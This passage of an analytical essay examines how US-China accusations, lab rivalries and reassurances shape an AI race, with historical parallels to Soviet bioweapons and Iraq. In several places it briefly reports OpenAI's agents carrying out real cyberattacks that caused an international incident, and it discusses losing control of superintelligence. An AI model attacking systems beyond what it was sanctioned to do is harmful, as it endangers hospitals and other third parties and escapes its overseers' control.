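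Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If the Chinese government agreed with them, it would have less reason to copy the American strategy of buying as many chips as possible.

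Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is weak evidence of what Xi wants, because Trump is known to prefer the term. Xinhua, China's state news agency, refers only to artificial intelligence in its account of the agreement, *Urgent* (2026).

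The more serious difficulty is telling whether China is holding back by choice or because it lacks chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. She adds that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of sector-specific data. If she is right, China's present strategy is sensible whether or not its leaders want to reach AGI first. The strategy could also change once Chinese factories make enough good chips, regardless of what Americans say about China.

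Rendall and colleagues conclude that, so far, only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. They warn that if Beijing is drawn into one, the United States might lose, or people might lose control of the technology, whichever country built it. The race might also lead to war, for instance by making a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous or by encouraging governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

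Their account of Chinese policy is better supported than their forecast that race talk could compel China to race. They cite only Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* for the forecast, and they give no example of American words changing a Chinese decision. The forecast could still be right, since it concerns a belief that has not yet taken hold in Beijing.

### The official replies

In February 2025, JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "some authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He named no country in that passage, but China's Foreign Ministry replied the next day. According to The Nation, a Pakistani newspaper, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Beijing opposed "drawing ideological lines" and turning economic and technological questions into political ones.

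Guo used the occasion to promote China's approach, saying that it helped developing countries build their own abilities, supported open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and valued AI security. At the summit itself, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing called China's role in governing AI "highly responsible". Around the same time, Chinese state media made a counter-accusation, reporting that cyberattacks on DeepSeek had come mostly from American internet addresses. Attackers can route traffic through another country, so the addresses alone did not show who carried out the attacks.

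Guo also spoke for China when a reporter asked about Amodei's essay in September 2026. He said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times was harsher. Its 13 September editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and argued that the essay's concern for global security concealed a plan to contain China. The charge had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate.

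In these replies, Chinese officials and state media defended China's record and questioned American motives. They did not announce new spending or tell Chinese laboratories to hurry. This fits the prediction that a routine accusation should change little, and the similarity of Guo's two answers suggests that the ministry has a standard response. But the replies are weak evidence of China's plans, because a government that had decided to race would also have good reason to talk about cooperation.

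Guo's audience probably included countries that might buy Chinese AI or vote with China in international bodies. Xi has called for developing countries to set up a framework for governing AI and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. When an American official describes AI as a struggle between democracies and dictatorships, Beijing has a chance to look like the more generous partner. The accusation may then increase competition for influence abroad without making anyone train a model faster.

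### Chen Yixin's own accusation

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on the same day as the Global Times editorial and one day after Amodei's. A minister's essay usually takes longer than a day to write and approve, so Chen's probably wasn't a reply to Amodei. Besides pointing to the hacking abilities of American models, Chen accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The Korea Times explains that he meant the United States. He also wrote that foreign spy agencies were using AI to collect national data, trade secrets and personal information.

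Chen listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. He wrote that in the hands of "hostile forces", the technology could threaten the country's political, institutional and ideological security. A safety researcher in California would share his worry about hacking but would hardly count criticism of the Communist Party as a danger. The two governments therefore begin talks about "AI safety" with different lists of what they want to prevent.

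Chen's essay deserves the same skepticism as warnings from American agencies with budgets to defend. He runs China's main civilian intelligence service, which gains authority when the leadership feels threatened. Even so, public evidence supported parts of his warning. OpenAI's agents had carried out real attacks two months earlier, and the American chip controls do hold back Chinese developers. His evidence that hostile states would use AI against the regime is harder to judge.

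He proposed establishing "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks" more quickly. This demand for defence and control could slow Chinese developers down if it meant more inspections, but it could also lead to larger cyber forces. The security dilemma applies to this Chinese proposal too, because American officials would have trouble telling a system for stopping attacks from one for carrying them out.

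### Safety advocates and Zhipu

Inside China, accusations may weaken people who want restraint even if official plans stay the same. The participant at the 2025 Shanghai conference described this effect when complaining about the first line of the American AI Action Plan. Anyone who proposes limits on Chinese laboratories has to explain why China should accept them while the United States openly seeks dominance. The American deregulators had made the same argument about China.

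The advocates of safeguards do not appear to have lost the argument altogether after that. Rendall and colleagues cite a Nature article from December 2025 about China's plan to lead the world in regulating AI, and Chen was still asking for tighter management of risks nine months later. But Chen was concerned with the regime's security, and the Shanghai participant probably had other kinds of safeguards in mind. We cannot tell from that participant's one remark, or from the angry blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, how common such views are among Chinese officials and researchers.

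On 25 June 2025 OpenAI published a blog post about Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.AI. OpenAI wrote that Zhipu had made "notable progress" and represented Chinese hopes for a self-reliant AI industry that could rival America's. It also drew attention to Zhipu's links with the government and its expansion abroad. According to Global Times' *Does OpenAI struggle with intensifying talent wars and internal strife* (2025), Zhipu had offices in the Middle East, Britain, Singapore and Malaysia, and joint "innovation centres" in countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam.

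Bill Gurley, an American venture capitalist, found the post very odd because it promoted a competitor. DeepSeek had received most of the world's attention that year, and OpenAI was now telling investors and customers about Zhipu too. Chinese commentators saw a different motive. Bi Qi, the chief scientist of China Telecom, noted that OpenAI had emphasised Zhipu's fundraising and foreign offices without claiming that its technology was better. He thought OpenAI wanted to persuade the American government to support it with favourable policies or money. Bi works for a state-owned company and spoke to a state newspaper, but American companies had used warnings about China to seek government support before.

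Zhipu went public after OpenAI's post, but it had taken the first formal step towards a listing in April 2025, two months before the post. The publicity could at most have helped a listing that was already under way. There is no good way to tell how much of the money it raised came from investors who first heard of Zhipu from OpenAI.

OpenAI's post doesn't seem to have done Zhipu lasting harm either. In September 2026 the three American security agencies considered it one of the six Chinese developers worth accusing by name, and it was still releasing new models that autumn. Its reported delays came from restrictions on computing power and better protection of American models. The US government had placed Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, five months before OpenAI wrote about it. Losing access to American technology appears to have mattered far more to Zhipu than anything an American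 competitor wrote.

### Accusations or chip controls

For China as a whole, the effects of accusations and restrictions are harder to separate. American officials usually accused China and restricted its access to technology in the same period, often for the same stated reasons. When Beijing then supported its own chip industry, it could have been responding to either, or continuing a policy that predates the 2022 export controls.

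OpenAI's post about Zhipu made an accusation without adding a restriction. So did Amodei's essay, at least at first, because Trump rejected its main proposal within two days. Neither led to a visible change in Chinese policy, which suggests that words from companies have little effect by themselves. The evidence is imperfect, though, because strict controls were already in place both times, and a Chinese decision to spend more might take years to become public.

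Washington relaxed one restriction while the hostile talk continued, and now lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chip with a licence. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described a "paucity of orders" for the chip in November 2026 and attributed it to China's wish to build its own. A government determined to reach AGI before the United States would presumably buy every good chip it could, so the low demand suggests that Beijing cares more about independence from American suppliers than about speed.

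That conclusion needs some caution, because Bessent had been under pressure over chip sales and had reason to suggest that they gave China little. Chinese companies also rented large amounts of advanced computing power abroad, which shows that they wanted more than they had at home. They may have been in a hurry even if the government was not.

Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a "tech chokepoint" over it. This helps explain why permission to buy American chips may not be enough to persuade Chinese buyers to rely on them. A chip that needs an American licence today may be unavailable next year, so buyers have to guess what Washington intends, and accusations can influence that guess. An official in Beijing who hears that America must stay ahead permanently has less reason to depend on American chips, even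 while they are on sale.

The controls are therefore the more convincing cause of China's latest efforts to make its own chips, since they changed what Chinese companies could buy. Hostile statements probably matter most when Washington loosens a control, because they make the change look temporary. Events supported that suspicion in November 2026, when the Commerce Department again tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

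### Talks in the same season

In the weeks after 8 September 2026, the two governments held their first formal discussion of AI, which suggests that accusations do not reliably produce a spiral.

| 2026 | Accusations and restrictions | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| **8 September** | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | |
| **12–14 September** | Amodei and Chen publish their essays; Foreign Ministry objects to Amodei's | |
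| **By 21 September** | | First AI dialogue, during trade talks in the United States |
| **25 September** | | Trump and Xi conclude a summit that sets up a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| **16 November** | Commerce Department tightens chip limits | |
| **19 November** | Licence rule for overseas data centres takes effect | Trump and Xi discuss military AI in Shenzhen |

China's Commerce Ministry announced that the first China-US dialogue on AI took place during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry had called the distillation charges groundless only two weeks earlier. An official account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider trade talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

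The September summit produced an agreement to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, the channel had no starting date. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

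In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government informs the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely case. Kyle Chan, also interviewed, expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

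These examples help explain why the two countries talked despite the accusations. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July had shown that an AI system could cause an international incident that no government wanted. Beijing's anger at Amodei would not protect a Chinese hospital from a similar attack. Governments that accuse each other of seeking dominance can still share an interest in knowing whether an attack was an accident.

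The talks are weaker evidence against a spiral than their timing suggests. The Wall Street Journal had reported in the spring that the two governments were considering official AI talks led by Bessent, and the governments had planned the September summit before the agencies issued their advisory. Cancelling the summit would have put agreements on tariffs and investment at risk. Trump had also publicly rejected Amodei's proposal, so Beijing didn't have to treat the essay as American policy. The presidents might have agreed on more without the accusations, though Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts it. He thinks the limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to America in AI to believe it can catch up.

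Hostile statements at home did not stop Bessent from negotiating either. In the spring, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Bessent wrote that the real danger to AI safety was letting any country except the United States "set the global standard". A few months later, he was preparing the incident channel with Chinese officials. Any audience costs he faced for changing his tone were evidently small.

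### What November produced

It is unclear whether the round due by November took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had held technical-level discussions. He said China had heard the American perspective but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Bessent was more hopeful before he left for China. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described a new dialogue in Shenzhen in which the governments would share testing methods and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

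Sharing such methods is close to what Rendall and colleagues recommend. They reason that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each gains by sharing what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority. Beijing would also learn more about American intentions from receiving useful safety work than from hearing another speech, although some tests reveal how to make a model more dangerous as well as safer.

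The clearest result from Shenzhen concerned the military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extends that principle to other military operations.

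Most of what is publicly known about the agreement comes from Bessent. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is broader and less definite than Bessent's version. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. They have also not settled which operations count as major, or whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in a few seconds counts as involved.

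In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using. He saw no conflict between that and the understanding on military AI. Since September, Beijing had apparently drawn a similar distinction, rejecting what Americans said about China while still sending officials to the talks.

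## When laboratories name one another as threats

Before American AI executives began warning about China, some of them were already afraid of each other. That fear led people to found new laboratories meant to be safer or more trustworthy than an existing one, and each became another competitor.

The best evidence is about OpenAI, because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company in 2024 and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, along with others that OpenAI published in its own defence. Each side had reason to choose emails that helped its case, and some emails are partly redacted. But the founders wrote most of them years before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence of what the founders feared than their statements in court.

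### Private fear of Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and Altman later recalled that DeepMind had seemed "impossibly far ahead", according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

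Musk feared DeepMind's aims as well as its lead. In February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". At the trial in 2026 he gave another reason for founding OpenAI. According to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026), he testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page had said it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity, as long as the AI survived. This is Musk's memory of a private conversation, so it is better evidence of Musk's motives than of Page's beliefs.

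The founders left all of this out of their public announcement in December 2015, which named no rival laboratory and promised to "freely collaborate" with other institutions (OpenAI, 2015). Three weeks earlier, Greg Brockman, another founder, had told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group, and that the message mostly had to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Some of those researchers worked at Google, so a public attack on the company might have put them off. Outsiders could therefore learn little from the announcement about the founders' hostility.

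Competition with Google still influenced OpenAI's announcement. Musk wanted a funding figure much larger than 100 million dollars "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. The post announced commitments of 1 billion dollars, but said OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. According to OpenAI's later account in Fortune (2024), it raised less than 45 million dollars from Musk as a non-profit and more than 90 million from other donors.

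The first practical effect of the rivalry was higher pay. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's new staff, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding salary by 100,000 dollars. Two months later Musk told colleagues it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That advice is reasonable for setting engineers' pay, but in the race models, following it would make a leader less careful.

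### From Google's power to Musk's

OpenAI's founders soon concluded that they could not compete with Google as a small non-profit. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, estimated that Google's main AI research group had about 100,000 graphics chips for training AI. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year to be in the business of building safe AGI.

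That month, Musk forwarded an article about China's new AI plan to Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually into a government project. The founders had already been discussing a new structure before the article appeared, and China gave them another argument for it.

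Negotiations over the new company then raised a second fear, that Musk himself could gain control of AGI. Musk wanted "unequivocally" to have initial control, though he said this would change quickly and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the votes on a larger board. In September Sutskever and Brockman told him that his plan gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

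In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit and should not risk destroying the world in a close race. He called this attitude "better red than dead", reversing the Cold War slogan. In the race models' terms, he was arguing for low enmity. The draft charter that Altman sent Musk in April included a promise to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first.

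Musk left the board in February. That December he said OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant next to Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically, and that it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI created a for-profit company in March 2019, explaining that it expected to need many billions and had been unable to raise that much as a non-profit. The founders had wanted an alternative to a powerful company, but trying to keep up with Google pushed them towards building a powerful company themselves.

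### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common claim that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and it is better to pursue your own with people you trust. This is a milder charge than Musk made against DeepMind. It concerns whose judgement to trust about building AI safely, and Anthropic did not present itself at launch as a defence against OpenAI.

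Anthropic initially held back from public releases. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once Claude's lead over the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic then became a commercial competitor, and by late 2025 businesses' preference for Claude was part of the pressure on OpenAI.

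Musk accused his rivals much more openly when he started xAI. He registered the company in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. In a television interview in April, he accused OpenAI of training its AI to lie and Page of not taking safety seriously. When Musk announced xAI in July, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) described both men as trying to build superintelligence to save humanity from extinction. Musk's company added to the pace of AI competition. In 2024 it opened a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips, which it said it had built in 122 days.

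In all three cases the founders could have tried to restrain the laboratory they distrusted, or worked on safety without building large models. They chose instead to develop advanced AI themselves, partly because they thought only a leading laboratory would have influence. OpenAI's draft charter said advocacy alone would not be enough. If that is right, distrust of one laboratory will usually lead to the founding of another, which needs much the same chips, researchers and investors.

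### Google's alarm and OpenAI's

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. That December, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google had reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to develop and release new AI products. Google planned to reveal more than 20 products in 2023, according to a second New York Times report, in Deccan Herald. The company prioritized accuracy and safety for its chatbot search demonstration but set a lower standard for other products, where it planned to reduce hateful, dangerous and false output instead of preventing it.

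The most detailed account of how this affected safety reviews is a Bloomberg investigation, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), published in Insurance Journal. It drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told reviewers in December that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. Products still had to score 100 per cent on child safety, but 80 or 85 per cent might be enough on fairness. In March 2023, according to people familiar with the matter, members of her team found in a risk evaluation that Google's chatbot, Bard, was not ready, and she overruled them. Google then opened Bard to the public as an "experiment".

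Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails. Some employees believed that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google's earlier caution also had commercial reasons. Advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue, and people have less reason to click on advertisements when a chatbot answers their questions directly. But Google did relax some standards in response to a competitor, which is stronger evidence for the race models than most of the laboratory experiments provide.

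Google was responding to ChatGPT, a product anyone could try, and would probably have hurried even if OpenAI's founders had never feared Google. But that fear had helped create OpenAI, which released ChatGPT. According to Grant and Metz, Google's researchers had developed the technology behind ChatGPT, and Google already had a chatbot that could rival it. OpenAI's arrival may therefore have affected when the public got such chatbots more than whether anyone could build them.

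Three years later, Altman declared a code red of his own. Google had released Gemini 3, which beat ChatGPT on several tests, and on 1 December 2025 he asked staff for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted better personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) reported that OpenAI delayed advertising, shopping agents and a more personal assistant called Pulse. Altman also promised a new reasoning model for the following week, according to Fortune (2025).

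The known delays at OpenAI mostly affected projects meant to make money, whereas Google had reassigned some of the people responsible for safety. OpenAI also postponed work on autonomous agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot, so the delay may have reduced risk for a while. The new model must have been nearly finished when Altman promised it, so the alarm probably had little effect on how OpenAI built it. But a promised release date makes it harder for testers to ask for another month.

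### How companies differ from states

OpenAI's founders feared losing to a rival because they thought the winner might gain power over everyone. Losing should otherwise be less frightening for a company than for a country, because companies cannot invade each other, and a company that falls behind can change its products or sell itself to a competitor.

Researchers change employers far more easily than officials change countries. Safety staff whose managers ignore them can join a competitor, which gives a company some reason to listen. But people who move also take ideas to their new employers, which keeps the laboratories close in capability. Staff can also leave to start a new competitor, as Anthropic's founders did. On balance, this movement probably speeds up the race.

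Shared investors have a more mixed effect. Google owns part of Anthropic and gains something if Anthropic wins, which should make Google less hostile, but such investments also pay for more laboratories to compete. OpenAI used Google's computers while its founders worried about Google, and in December 2018 Altman was working on a deal to move that computing to Microsoft.

Companies can also sue each other, though Musk's case did little to restrain OpenAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the non-profit's purpose to make money. In May 2026 a jury decided that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His lawyer reserved the right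 to appeal, DW reported. Altman had described the lawsuit as business competition, saying of Musk, "He's a competitor and we're doing well", in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. The case was more useful as a source of evidence, including private emails of a kind that no court could make the Chinese and American governments publish about each other.

A shared regulator could do the most to slow a race between companies, because no laboratory can gain an advantage by skipping a test that all of them have to pass. Jervis pointed out that states have no such authority above them. The American government has this power over its own companies, but it made its reviews of new models voluntary.

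Joint commitments are weaker, since companies can usually break them without a penalty. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. An agreement to slow down, which several executives supported in September 2026, would be harder to reach, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Suspicion between laboratories also hinders cooperation. In January 2018 Brockman described the Partnership on AI, an organisation for cooperation between laboratories and other groups, as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

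### Whether competition can raise safety standards

Amodei has argued that competition can also produce a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice, customers and recruits reward the company, and competitors copy the practice to avoid looking careless. Brockman hoped for something similar in 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI should keep others "honest and open via leading by example".

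Supporters of this view can point to the companies' safety policies. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed with its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's theory, but Britain had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so the companies may have been responding to governments as much as to each other.

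A dispute over xAI is better evidence that public criticism from competitors can help. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that laboratories usually publish. Researchers Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a report in August. The criticism was specific, and xAI could answer it without delaying a product. However, xAI may have planned to publish the report anyway, and people had been using the model for weeks before it appeared.

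That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published the results. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them, so its tests could be more demanding than a company's own. But both companies have to agree to give access.

Competitors have had less success getting each other to delay a release. When the New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take, Altman wrote on Twitter that this obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful. Google released Bard two months later.

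## Statements that a rival is behind, and why they are doubted

Listeners often disbelieve reassuring statements, even true ones, although such statements ought to slow a race if accusations can speed one up. How much listeners should believe a reassuring statement depends partly on whose capability or intentions the speaker is describing.

Scott Bessent was talking about other people's laboratories when he said in Dallas that the Chinese could never get ahead. Listeners can learn from such a claim what the speaker believes, or wants others to believe, but only indirectly what the rival can do. The speaker may want credit for the lead, or may want to sell the rival something and so need it to look harmless. A statement that a rival is behind is most believable from someone who loses by making it, such as an air force general whose budget depends on the threat from enemy missiles.

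A government that says "we are not racing" knows its own plans, but a government racing in secret would say the same thing, because it would gain a lot if its rival relaxed. Plans can also change, as British critics of Germany's assurances pointed out in 1909.

When a laboratory's leaders say "we are behind," they are comparing their own models, which they know well, with a competitor's, and they can only guess what the competitor has not yet released. They might say it to make the competitor complacent, to avoid new export controls or to get help from their government. Saying it also hurts their business, because customers and investors prefer a leader. The admission is therefore better evidence when they make it to investors than to a foreign diplomat.

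### Why true denials fail

One photograph can prove that a country has missiles, but to prove that it has none, a government has to rule out every place they might be, and a suspicious listener can always think of another. The best evidence may also be secret. Eisenhower could not fully explain his doubts about the missile gap without revealing what his spy planes had photographed.

Even without these difficulties, a denial does little to change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival has a hidden weapons programme. Governments without a programme always deny having one, and governments with a programme deny it 95 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 57 of the 60 with a programme would deny it, and so would all 40 without one. The denial therefore lowers the listener's suspicion only from 60 per cent to about 59 per cent (57/97). Silence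 would raise it to 100 per cent, because in this example only governments with a programme stay silent. A government without a programme therefore has to deny having one, even though the denial will persuade almost nobody.

### The end of the American biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Over the next three years the country destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists and began converting the laboratories to other uses. Although this was much more than a verbal assurance, the Soviet leadership responded by approving a massive expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the approval to the end of 1971, when the Americans were still destroying their weapons.

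The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but American and Soviet negotiators had removed the on-site inspections that Britain had proposed. The Soviet programme, which broke the treaty from the day it came into force in 1975, eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some factories were on standby to start making thousands of tons of disease agents within a year of an order.

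Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls Soviet distrust of Nixon's decision an important factor. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former weapons laboratories that the National Cancer Institute was taking over. The conversion had hardly begun, so the building was much as the army had left it. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. A reporter for the journal *Science* wondered whether the Russians still suspected that weapons research was continuing.

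Soviet officials argued then, and Russian officials still argue, that the Americans had closed the military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies. The visitors could accept everything they saw in a closed laboratory and still believe this. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence never found where in the United States such work might be going on between 1971 and 1992, but a believer could take that as a sign of good concealment.

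Some of the people who spread the theory probably knew it was false. Scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB, the state security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, the military intelligence service, must have known from raw reports that the Americans had stopped, but they did not necessarily tell the officials below them. The GRU had often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for the weapons they wanted.

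The FBI and the US Army made the problem worse. From 1965 they fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on messages claiming that a secret offensive programme continued. The CIA and the National Security Council did not find out until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

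It is uncertain how much harm the deception did. In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book by the Federation of American Scientists. Two years later, citing interviews with Soviet officials and senior scientists, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements could be right if Soviet leaders had enough other reasons to expand the programme.

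Soviet officials had several reasons to want a biological weapons programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo, wanted money to rebuild Soviet genetics, which Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed for years. He reportedly said that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, but that one weapon would get full support. The programme's military head, General Yefim Smirnov, faced colleagues who thought biological weapons pointless for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. Nixon's decision to give up such weapons threatened to strengthen their case, because it suggested that the Americans also thought the weapons had little military use, so Smirnov had a strong reason to argue that the Americans were lying. The General Staff was also worried about a war with China and generally wanted any new technology the Americans might have.

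The scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed were not senior enough to know how the leadership reached its decision, and the military archives are closed. The available evidence suggests that disbelief in Nixon's renunciation gave supporters of the Soviet programme an argument they needed, though it did not start the programme. A true reassurance is especially likely to fail if influential people on the other side would lose money or authority by accepting it.

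After the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected in 1989, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow to close its weapons programme on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Nobody could have told from their words alone that Nixon had been truthful and Gorbachev had not.

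### Iraq before 2003

In 2003, Iraq's government could not convince the United States that it no longer had weapons it had once hidden. After the 1991 war over Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons after the 2003 invasion, Iraq declared only part of its chemical and missile programmes and tried to hide its nuclear and biological ones.

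The inspections were more thorough than Iraq's leaders expected. In July 1991 Saddam Hussein ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who ran the weapons industries, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons without telling the inspectors. Iraq did not document the destruction, so it lost its best evidence that the weapons no longer existed. If inspectors know a country made 100 warheads and can account for only 70, they cannot tell whether it destroyed the other 30 or hid them. One of Saddam's advisers later said the secret destruction had been as damaging to Iraq as invading Kuwait.

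Admitting more did not help Iraq either. In August 1995 Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan, and new evidence of weapons activity undermined Iraq's case at the United Nations. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the trap Iraq's leaders faced from 1991 onwards. Each new revelation made the sanctions less likely to end, but continued denial also kept them in place.

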